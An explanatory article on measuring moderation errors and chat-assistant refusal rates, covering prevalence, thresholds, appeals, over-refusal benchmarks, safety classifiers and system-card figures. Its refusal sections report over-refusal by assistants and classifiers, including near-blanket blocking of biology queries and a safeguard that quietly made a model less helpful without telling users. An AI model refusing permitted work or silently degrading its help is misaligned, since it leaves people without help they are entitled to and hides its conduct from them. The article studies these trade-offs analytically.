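With enough reviewers, recall would have stayed at 78.5% and 129 violating posts would have remained up, three times as many as before. The reviewer shortage leaves up another 90 that scored high enough for review but that nobody read. Missed violations therefore rise fivefold when violations triple, even though the model works as before. The reviewers seem more productive, since 70% of the posts they read violate the rules, up from a third.

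The platform could lower the upper threshold instead. If it automatically removed the 300 highest-scoring posts in the queue and gave reviewers the remaining 200, it would catch the 90 violations that went unread. But it would also remove 90 permitted posts that a reviewer would have kept. YouTube made a similar choice in 2020.

Another option is to add capacity, and platforms increasingly use language models for this. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes models that remove posts from the review queue when they classify them as harmless with high confidence. In the surge, removing 200 innocent posts this way would have left reviewers with exactly 300 posts, all of them violating. The models can also replace reviewers. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) covers a report that Meta will reroute more of its human review requests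 to language models by the end of the year. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes early tests in which AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If models do most of the reviewing, computing costs will limit capacity more than staffing does, and a surge should be easier to handle.

### Why removals don't measure harm

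Removals in the example rise from 160 to 384 during the surge, a factor of 2.4, while violating posts left up rise by a factor of five. Someone who saw only the removals might conclude that moderation was improving. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that a rise in hate-speech takedowns could come from more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy. Google's *Transparency Center* reports that more than 20.7 million YouTube videos were removed in the second half of 2025, and that total alone is compatible with all three explanations.

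The *proactive rate* has a similar defect. It is the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. When Facebook's rate for hate speech was over 97%, Facebook (2021) acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the figure doesn't measure what the company misses. A platform that removed only one post would have a proactive rate of 100% if it found that post before any user reported it.

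Facebook's preferred measure is *prevalence*, the share of all content views that go to violating content. The company samples views, has people label the content, and calculates the violating share. A post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its number of views. Facebook compares measuring prevalence to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube calculates its *violative view rate* in the same way, but leaves out spam.

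Neither measure accounts for severity. A view of a mild insult and a view of a death threat count equally towards overall prevalence. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines the total impact of bad content as the number of views multiplied by the harm per view, and describes the harm per view as much harder to gauge than the number of views.

Platform prevalence is also different from the base rate π, because it mostly measures what is left after enforcement. If every post got the same number of views and removals were instant, the relation would be

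prevalence = π × (1 − recall) / (1 − removal rate)

In the example, prevalence is 0.44% on a normal day and 2.2% during the surge, while the base rates are 2% and 5.8%. Prevalence rises faster than the base rate because recall falls at the same time. If a platform's prevalence doubles, it may therefore have twice as much harmful content, or the same amount and weaker enforcement.

The current figures are small. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube's violative view rate was 0.10–0.12% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14–0.15% in the second. It had been 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 and 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives prevalence by type of violation. In the second quarter of 2026, adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook,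 and violent and graphic content for 0.20–0.21%.

A policy change can move these figures without any change in what people watch. In its log *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, Google attributes a slight increase in the violative view rate to stricter rules on online gambling, introduced in early 2025. Some videos that were allowed under the old rules counted as violations under the new ones. This is concept change, and it makes a platform with stricter rules look worse.

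Measured prevalence also depends on how well people label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content to better training for labellers. Such a rise means that earlier figures were too low.

Measuring rare violations requires very large random samples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a model to guide the sampling and a language model to label the content, to address the cost. Pinterest measures the share of views that went to violating content each day, so a team can notice a surge much sooner than with a quarterly figure.

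### YouTube's automated removals in 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic sharply reduced the number of people available to review YouTube videos. In a blog post that August, *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, the company explained that it had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, relying on automated systems for decisions that people would normally have checked. In sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

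YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second. Removals in the two sensitive areas more than tripled. Uploaders appealed about 325,000 of the second-quarter removals, and YouTube reinstated roughly half of those videos, compared with one in four appealed videos in the first quarter.

Tubefilter (2020) reports 5.9 million removals, 109,000 appeals and 24,000 reinstatements on YouTube in the last quarter of 2019, before the pandemic. On these figures, YouTube reversed 0.4% of all its removals that quarter, compared with about 1.4% in the second quarter of 2020. The comparison is approximate because YouTube later revised its appeal data for the 2019 quarter.

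The true share of wrong removals in that quarter was probably between 1.4% and 50%. It would be 1.4% if every wrongly removed video had led to a successful appeal, but that is probably too low because many uploaders never appeal. It would be 50% if removals that weren't appealed had been wrong as often as those that were, but that is almost certainly too high because people have more reason to appeal when they think they are right.

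The additional removals did not visibly reduce the violative view rate, the share of views that went to violating videos, which was 0.17–0.20% in the first quarter and 0.18–0.21% in the second. Many of the extra videos may have had few viewers, or people may have uploaded more violating videos during the lockdowns. The rate might also have risen much further if YouTube had left the videos up until a person could review them. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

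When automatic decisions replaced human review, YouTube lost the step that separated violating videos from innocent ones in the middle range of scores. Changing the threshold could reduce wrongful removals only by leaving more violating videos up, or the reverse. By September 2020, the company was returning more of these decisions to people.

### Meta's higher thresholds in 2025

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced in a speech (transcribed by Tech Policy Press) that Meta would tune its filters to require much higher confidence before taking content down. For less serious violations, the company would wait for a user's report instead of scanning for them. His reason was that the filters removed a lot of content that they shouldn't.

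Meta removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, which corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90%. These figures exclude its campaigns against large-scale spam.

Besides raising thresholds, Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Much like a higher threshold, a second layer prevents some wrongful removals but misses more violating posts. Suppose a reviewer removes 90% of violating posts and 5% of innocent ones. Given 100 violating and 200 innocent posts, one reviewer removes 90 violating posts and 10 innocent ones. If a second reviewer has to agree and makes independent mistakes, they remove an average of 81 violating posts and 0.5 innocent ones. Real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases,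 so a second review would prevent fewer wrongful removals than this.

By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75%. These figures do not by themselves show that each removal had become more reliable, because a company that removes half as much content with the same precision also makes half as many mistakes. Meta's removals did fall in a range of policy areas.

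Meta first published a global precision figure in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which reported more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Less than 1% of all content was removed, and less than 0.1% was removed by mistake. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. This looks like an improvement on the 80% to 90% implied by the rougher estimate for December 2024, but Meta may have calculated that estimate differently.

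A higher threshold should also let more violations through. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta attributed this to a spike in March. Most other categories hardly changed. Violent and graphic content rose more, and its later history illustrates how hard such figures are to interpret:

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
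|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) contains the explanation for the fourth quarter. The share of views roughly tripled in a year and a half, during which Meta gave reasons involving the base rate, the system's recall and the measurement itself. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the increase. The labelling also changed in 2025, so if the earlier labels missed many violations, comparing the first and last rows would greatly overstate the effect of the new thresholds.

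The mostly flat figures in other categories are weak evidence that the change was harmless. Meta reported the drop in mistakes for the United States, but prevalence for Facebook as a whole. If a tenth of all views were American, a 50% rise in prevalence there would increase the overall figure by only 5%, too little to show after rounding. Prevalence also counts only views of posts that break Meta's current rules. The company relaxed its hate speech policy in the same month, so posts that the new policy allows no longer count.

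Critics used different measures and found larger effects. *More Transparency and Less Spin* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, March 2025) warned that Meta's policy changes could halt enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (Engadget) accused Meta of spinning the first results as a victory. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a later report from the Center, which found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (eNCA, 2026) covers a watchdog's finding that violent threats against members of Congress rose steeply after the rollback.

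These results and Meta's can both be true, because comments aimed at a few hundred politicians make up a tiny share of what people see on Facebook. Threats against them could multiply without noticeably changing the overall prevalence. But a count of comments that remain on the site is ambiguous in the same way as Meta's series, since it rises both when people write more abuse and when the platform removes less of it. Weaker enforcement is a plausible cause because the increase followed the policy change, though American politics also changed during those months.

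Prevalence can also fall without stricter thresholds. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of Facebook views that went to nudity and sexual activity dropped from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Global precision stayed about the same. A model that ranks posts better can reduce misses without adding false positives, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

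### Errors and appeals under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on their automated moderation and the complaints they receive. According to the European Commission, the first reports in a common format date from February 2026. Google's report for the first half of 2025, which predates that format, shows why error rates from different services are hard to compare.

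Google had people check a random sample of all user contributions to Google Maps and found that 88% of automated decisions were correct (95% confidence interval: 81% to 92%). Accuracy ranged from 72% for Maltese to 94% for Greek and Norwegian. The 88% includes decisions to leave contributions alone, so an operator can't tell from it how many removals were correct. If fewer than 12% of contributions violated the rules, a system that approved everything would have been more accurate, as with the toxic comments in CivilComments.

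Error rates estimated from appeals depend heavily on the denominator. On Google Shopping, 71% of the appeals Google closed during the period succeeded. But merchants and other users appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions, so successful appeals overturned fewer than 0.05% of them. The 71% covers only the small group of people who thought it worth appealing, while using the 0.05% as an error rate means assuming that every unappealed action was correct.

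YouTube decided about 441,000 complaints from EU users on their merits and reversed its original decision in 56% of them. Most of those reversals concerned limits on earning money from a video. The appeals page of Google's *Transparency Report* lists 9.46 million videos removed worldwide in one quarter, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements. So 15% of appeals succeeded, and YouTube reversed about 0.8% of removals.

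Error rates measured by sampling don't depend on who chooses to appeal. To calculate precision, Meta draws a sample of the content it has acted on and has people label it again. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties, and that the results cover most but not yet all enforcement actions. The labellers still apply Meta's reading of its rules, so disagreement with that reading won't appear as an error.

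Under the Digital Services Act, users can get a second opinion by taking a dispute to a certified outside settlement body, but the body needs to see the content. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* covers the first transparency report by one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, which received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. More than 3,300 were within its scope, and it had decided about 1,500 of those. YouTube supplied no content, so the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about it. Such a small and selected group of cases can reveal particular mistakes, but not how common they are.

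### Reviewers when violations are rare

Reviewers' judgements can depend on how many violations they have seen recently, although the surge example assumed that reviewers always judge correctly. Psychologists have found such effects in opposite directions.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. Half of the dots came from the blue end throughout for one group, while that share fell to 6% for the other. As blue dots became rare, the second group started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals, which are closer to what a moderator judges. When there were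 few unethical proposals, participants began to reject innocuous ones.

Searches for rare objects give the opposite result, which researchers call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in experts. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

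In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found a reason for the difference. As blue dots became rarer, participants became more reluctant to call a dot blue if they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more willing if they weren't. The same happened with shapes that ranged from rounded to pointed. Levari (2022) explained the widening of categories with an older theory that people judge each item partly by its rank among the items they have recently seen.

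The reviewer without feedback acts somewhat like a system with a fixed flag rate. When violations become rarer, the reviewer loosens the standard and flags more innocent posts, which partly offsets the drop in flagged violations. The reviewer with feedback acts more like a system that corrects for prior shift, which can reduce total errors but increases the share of violations that the reviewer misses.

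Moderators are likely to meet both conditions. In the surge example, the share of violations among the posts they read rises from a third to 70%. On a quiet day, it would fall well below a third if the platform lowered the threshold to keep them busy. Some moderators get regular feedback from quality checks, while others rarely learn whether they were right. None of these experiments tested content moderators, so the size of the effect in a review queue is uncertain.

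Violations may be rarest in the samples that people label to measure prevalence. In a random sample of views, about one item in 1,000 might violate a given rule. If labellers missed 30% of those violations, they would measure a prevalence of 0.07% instead of the true 0.10%. If they instead applied the rule too broadly and wrongly marked one in 2,000 innocent items, they would measure 0.15%. That extra 0.05 percentage points is as large as the rise in violent and graphic content that Meta attributed to real-world events in the first half of 2026.

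Platforms can counteract these shifts. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a good standard through later periods with few targets and no feedback. A moderation team could do something similar by mixing posts with known labels into the queue. Audits that sample more high-scoring posts also make violations less rare for labellers.

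A language model that receives each post in a separate prompt has no memory of earlier posts, so a day with few violations can't change its standard for flagging. The proportions within a prompt can still affect it. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced contextual calibration in 2021, found that GPT-3 tended to repeat whichever label was most common among the examples it was given. A prompt with nine innocent examples and one violation could therefore make such a model flag less, just as people flag less when targets are rare.

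Meta now also uses AI to measure prevalence, which could make the labels more consistent from one quarter to the next. But if similar models remove posts and label the samples, they may make the same mistakes. A violation that both models miss stays up and goes uncounted, so measured prevalence could be low where enforcement is failing. To detect this, Meta would need people to label some of the same random sample without seeing the model's labels.

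## Refusal rates in chat assistants

When a chat assistant refuses a request, it makes much the same decision as a moderation system that flags a post. The refusal can come from the language model itself or from a separate classifier that blocks the exchange. Either can wrongly allow a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Researchers call the second error *over-refusal*. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a model that won't explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty* because the question contains the word "kill".

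### The same assistant, different rates

The meaning of a refusal rate depends on which requests it covers. On a test set of harmful requests, it is the assistant's recall, so higher is better. Lower is better on a test set of harmless requests that look harmful, where it is a false-positive rate for hard cases. On live traffic, it combines correct and mistaken refusals, so it depends on what share of requests are harmful.

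Suppose an assistant refuses 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. This is what happens to 10,000 requests:

| Harmful requests | Harmful and refused | Harmless and refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 1.9% |
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 5.5% |

The assistant behaves the same way in every row. Someone who saw only the overall rate rise from 1.9% to 5.5% might wrongly conclude that the developer had made the assistant stricter.

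A developer can also meet a target for the overall refusal rate by making the assistant worse. Suppose the developer responds to user complaints by deciding to cut refusals from 1.9% to 1% of 10,000 requests. The developer could improve the assistant until it refuses 90 harmful requests and only 10 harmless ones. But an assistant that helped with every harmful request and still refused 1% of the harmless ones would refuse 99 requests, so it would meet the target too. If the number of harmful requests then rose to 500, any assistant held to 1% would have to answer at least 400 of them, because it could refuse only 100 requests in total.

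The refusal rate for harmless requests isn't constant either. If an assistant refuses 10% of harmless chemistry questions and 0.1% of other harmless requests, it refuses about 0.2% of all harmless requests when chemistry makes up 1% of them. If chemistry's share rises to 5%, perhaps before exams, the rate triples to about 0.6%.

*BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often two of Anthropic's Claude models declined to assess genetic sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 83% of the time for toxins and 38% for benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76% and 7%. The models' overall rates would look fairly similar, at 60% and 42%, if half of the sequences were toxins, but would be 38% and 7% if only 1% were.

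In independent tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the share of requests that its safeguards blocked varied widely from test to test. When its classifiers block a request, the system either refuses or passes the request to a less capable model, which is called a *fallback*. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the classifiers blocked about 8% of tasks in one index of economically useful work, 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and nearly all of one tester's biology and cybersecurity questions.

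Vals AI scored the model twice, once with fallback answers and once counting every refusal as a failure. The stricter scoring lowered the model's overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37% of those questions.

### What counts as a refusal

Many responses are neither full help nor a plain refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale. At step 1 the model answers directly, and at step 2 it hedges or offers a safe alternative. Step 3 is a clear refusal, and by step 5 the model refuses even safe related requests or ends the conversation. Counting step 2 as a refusal produces a higher refusal rate from the same responses.

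The method of measuring refusals also has to fit the question. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures over-refusal by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A safety classifier would not detect over-refusal, because it would correctly label a polite refusal of a harmless request as safe. But a phrase list misses refusals that are worded differently.

Developers often use a second language model to judge whether a response is a refusal. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) compared such a judge's labels with their own on 150 responses and found about 91% agreement. In 12 of the 13 disagreements, the tested model had given a qualified answer that the judge accepted but that was a refusal under the rubric.

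As in audits of rare violations, a judge's false positives matter most when refusals are rare. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of ordinary answers as refusals, a true over-refusal rate of 0.3% would be measured as about 1.3%.

### Choosing a threshold

Jain and colleagues also developed a way to adjust a model's refusal rate without retraining it. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to begin each response with a special token that marks the response as a refusal or an answer. (A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one.) The model therefore gives a probability of refusing before it writes anything else, and it refuses whenever that probability is above a threshold set by the operator.

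The test set had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Besides harm, the reasons for refusing included missing information and requests for personal opinions, which a language model doesn't have.

The model wrongly refused 13.3% of answerable requests with ordinary sampling and 22.8% at a threshold of 0.1. The threshold also raised correct refusals by 0.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the category.

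The researchers got better results with five refusal tokens, one for each category. Lowering a single threshold raises refusals in every category, including those where the model already refuses enough. With separate tokens, they lowered the threshold only for the two categories in which models tended to refuse too little. Correct refusals rose from about 85% to 90% in one and from 86% to 94% in the other, while refusals of answerable requests hardly changed, from 11.6% to 11.9%.

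The token doesn't fully determine the response. In one test, the model produced 1,048 refusal tokens and the judge counted 1,065 refusals, but the token and the response disagreed in 75 cases. In many of these, the model announced a refusal, said it had no personal opinions, and then answered anyway.

A threshold can control either the overall refusal rate or an error rate, depending on how the operator chooses it. Lowering it until the assistant refuses 2% of all traffic imposes a marginal constraint. If the operator instead picks a threshold at which the assistant refuses 1% of harmless requests, this caps the false-positive rate. Jain and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold by its rate of false refusals or by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

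The F1 score depends on the base rate. In the test set, 73% of requests should have been refused, and a threshold of 0.1 gave the best F1 score for the two adjusted categories. The best threshold would generally be higher in live traffic, where a much smaller share of requests should be refused.

A separate misuse classifier scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold. Its operator has the same choice, though the choice matters little when harmful requests are very rare.

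### A limit on average harm

Developers can also build the trade-off into training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a model learns to produce responses that people prefer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates those preferences into two scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. Training then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as

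average of [reward − λ × (cost − d)]

The training procedure raises λ while the average cost is above the limit, so harmful responses lose more points. It lowers λ once the cost is below the limit, so helpfulness counts for more.

Safety is hard to guarantee for every possible response, so *Safe RLHF* limits the average cost of responses instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the resulting weakness "safety compensation". Suppose a cost of zero or less means that a response is safe, and the limit is zero. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 have an average of −0.4, which meets the limit even though one response in ten is seriously harmful.

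The average also depends on the mix of training requests. If a model's responses have an average cost of 2 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, the average is −0.4 when 20% of requests are harmful and 0.5 when half of them are. The same model meets the limit in the first case and exceeds it in the second. A team that raises the share of harmful requests in the training data therefore makes the constraint stricter without changing d.

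This limit doesn't fix a refusal rate, because a model can meet it by refusing or by giving safe answers to risky questions. Only the reward discourages over-refusal, because refusing a harmless request is unhelpful.

Later work tightens the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and develops a method that does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes an approach that constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average, which makes it harder for many mild responses to offset a severe one.

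The table compares these methods with a quota on refusals:

| Method | What it holds steady | When harmful requests become more common |
|---|---|---|
| Quota on refusals | Overall refusal rate | The assistant answers more of them |
| Fixed threshold on a token's probability or a classifier's score | Both error rates, if each class of request looks the same as before | The overall refusal rate rises |
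| Threshold refitted on harmless requests | False-positive rate | The overall refusal rate rises |
| Limit on average harm | Average cost over the training requests | The finished model may exceed the limit |

### Over-refusal benchmarks

The best-known early test of over-refusal is XSTest, from 2023, which includes 250 harmless prompts that look unsafe. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with a much larger collection, including a hard subset. Most current models pass XSTest easily. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on public benchmarks in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, or one to seven of the 250.

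The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer benchmark, so their low XSTest scores don't mean that over-refusal has disappeared. Developers may have trained their models on prompts like those in XSTest, or FalseReject may contain harder cases. A cautious person might also hesitate to answer some of FalseReject's prompts, so the benchmark's labels affect the rate.

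In Jordan's results for Claude Opus 5 on the hard subset of OR-Bench, the model refused 6.2% of the prompts and a classifier blocked another 17.4%. A test of the model alone would have missed nearly three quarters of the refusals users would have seen, so evaluations should record the source of each refusal.

Over-refusal is also common in models that process audio. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found average rates of 66.2% for Gemini-2.5 and 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni. Rates fell for all models when the researchers added a written description of the background, which suggests that some refusals came from missing context.

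The benchmarks deliberately collect the harmless requests that models are most likely to refuse. Such requests are a small part of normal traffic, so none of these figures estimates how often ordinary users are refused.

### Blocked requests in live traffic

Anthropic has published some of the few refusal figures for production traffic. They concern its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. A later version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would get such a refusal about every 13 days with the first version and every 100 days with the later one.

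*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on production traffic, without limiting it to harmless queries. This matters little here, because even if the figure counts every blocked request, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

Anthropic reports how often attacks succeed as well as the block rate, because a low block rate doesn't show that a classifier works. A classifier that blocked nothing would have a block rate of zero. In Anthropic's tests of the first version, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. This is an error rate for harmful requests only, and it is hard to measure in live traffic because nobody knows which successful attacks went unnoticed.

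An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a few users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, but 26% of those in the harder GPQA. If one request in 1,000 were as difficult as the GPQA questions, these false flags would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, but a chemist who asked such questions every day would have about a quarter of them refused.

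Claude Fable 5 launched with a much broader safeguard, which blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company did this deliberately, accepting many false positives because it considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the range of blocked requests, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new version misses, but Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

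How large the problem looks also depends on whether it is measured per session or per request. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. If a session contains 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, then fallbacks in 5% of sessions would mean fallbacks on only about 0.26% of requests. Real fallbacks probably cluster in certain sessions, so the share of requests could be much higher.

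Some restrictions don't appear in refusal rates. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to a safeguard that made Fable 5 less helpful for developing competing language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, and later retreated from the policy. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests.

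### Refusal figures in system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports separate rates for harmful requests and for harmless requests on sensitive topics. The tests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. For harmful requests, Anthropic counts responses that don't help with the harm, whether the model refuses or safely redirects the user.

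| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Same, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Developers use the API to build their own products, and claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer site. Both use the same models, but on claude.ai the models also receive standing instructions from Anthropic. These instructions make every model in the table safer and more likely to refuse harmless requests.

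Whether the instructions are worth using depends on the base rate of harmful requests. For Fable 5.1, they prevent 4.86 harmful responses per 100 harmful requests and add 0.34 refusals per 100 harmless ones. If half of all requests were harmful, the instructions would prevent about 14 harmful responses for each added refusal. If only 1% were harmful, they would add about seven refusals for each harmful response prevented. Ordinary traffic includes many requests that no model would refuse, so the instructions would probably add fewer refusals in practice.

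Fable 5.1 scored lower on harmful requests through the API partly because Anthropic counted a response as a failure if it refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. Many of these responses also discouraged the user, and Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative.

These tests leave out the classifiers that screen live traffic. By the same measure, the earlier Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests through the API, although its classifiers blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Estimating how often users can't get an answer requires both the model's refusal rate and the classifiers' block rate.

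The overall refusal rate can also stay nearly the same when both error rates change. Anthropic (2026) tested coding agents on 61 harmful requests related to cybersecurity and 61 permitted ones, running each ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of the harmful requests and helped with 88.7% of the permitted ones. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, refused 84.3% and helped with 98.9%. If every permitted request that a model did not help with counts as a refusal, the overall refusal rate rose only from 39% to 43%. Yet the new model made about half as many errors on harmful requests and about a tenth as many on permitted ones.

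Changing only the willingness to refuse, like moving a threshold, would have reduced one kind of error but increased the other. This seems to be roughly what happened with Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic, it refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Small test sets can't measure very low rates precisely. In a test about elections, Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests and refused one of 300 legitimate ones (0.33%). Even with no failures in 300 independent trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

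### Equal refusals for opposing views

A developer may also want an assistant to refuse requests from different political sides equally often. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said the models refused less than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3 (Axios, *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025). Meta also put the rate of unequal refusals at less than 1%, according to interest.co.nz.

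Part of that balance could come from refusing less. Suppose Meta measured both figures on matched pairs of requests, one from each side. With a refusal rate of 7%, up to 14% of pairs could have one request refused and the other answered, compared with at most 4% of pairs at a refusal rate of 2%. Fewer refusals aren't always better, though. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that refusals are an important part of making a model usable for many people.

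Equal refusal rates don't show that an assistant treats two groups equally if the groups ask for different things. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests from each of two parties' supporters, and 50 of the first group's requests and 10 of the second's ask for false information about how to vote. If it refuses 90% of such requests and 1% of all others, whoever sends them, it will refuse 5.5% of the first group's requests and 1.9% of the second's. To lower the first group's rate to 1.9%, it would have to answer at least 31 of the 50 requests for false information. A rule that requires equal output rates for demographic groups has the same problem.

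Matched prompts control for differences in what each political side usually asks for, so those differences can't explain why an assistant refuses only one prompt in a pair. Anthropic's public test contains 1,350 pairs on 150 political topics. For example, a pair might consist of requests for the same kind of text about healthcare policy, one from a Democratic point of view and the other from a Republican one.

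Matching also reveals imbalances that cancel out in the totals. An assistant could refuse 2% of requests from each side but on different topics, so the two overall rates would be equal even though 4% of the pairs received unequal treatment.

A model can answer both requests and still treat them differently. Anthropic gives the example of a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other. In its test, a model therefore grades whether the two answers are similar in depth and quality, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the assistant refuses. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* gives the first results for similar depth and quality, from November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4's low score is compatible with Meta's low figure for unequal refusals, because the two measure different things.

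The 66% depends partly on the grader. Anthropic repeated the test on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader in *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, and the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as balanced when an answer only noted that the issue was complex, or when one side's text was clearly more persuasive. The Claude grader marked such pairs as unbalanced.

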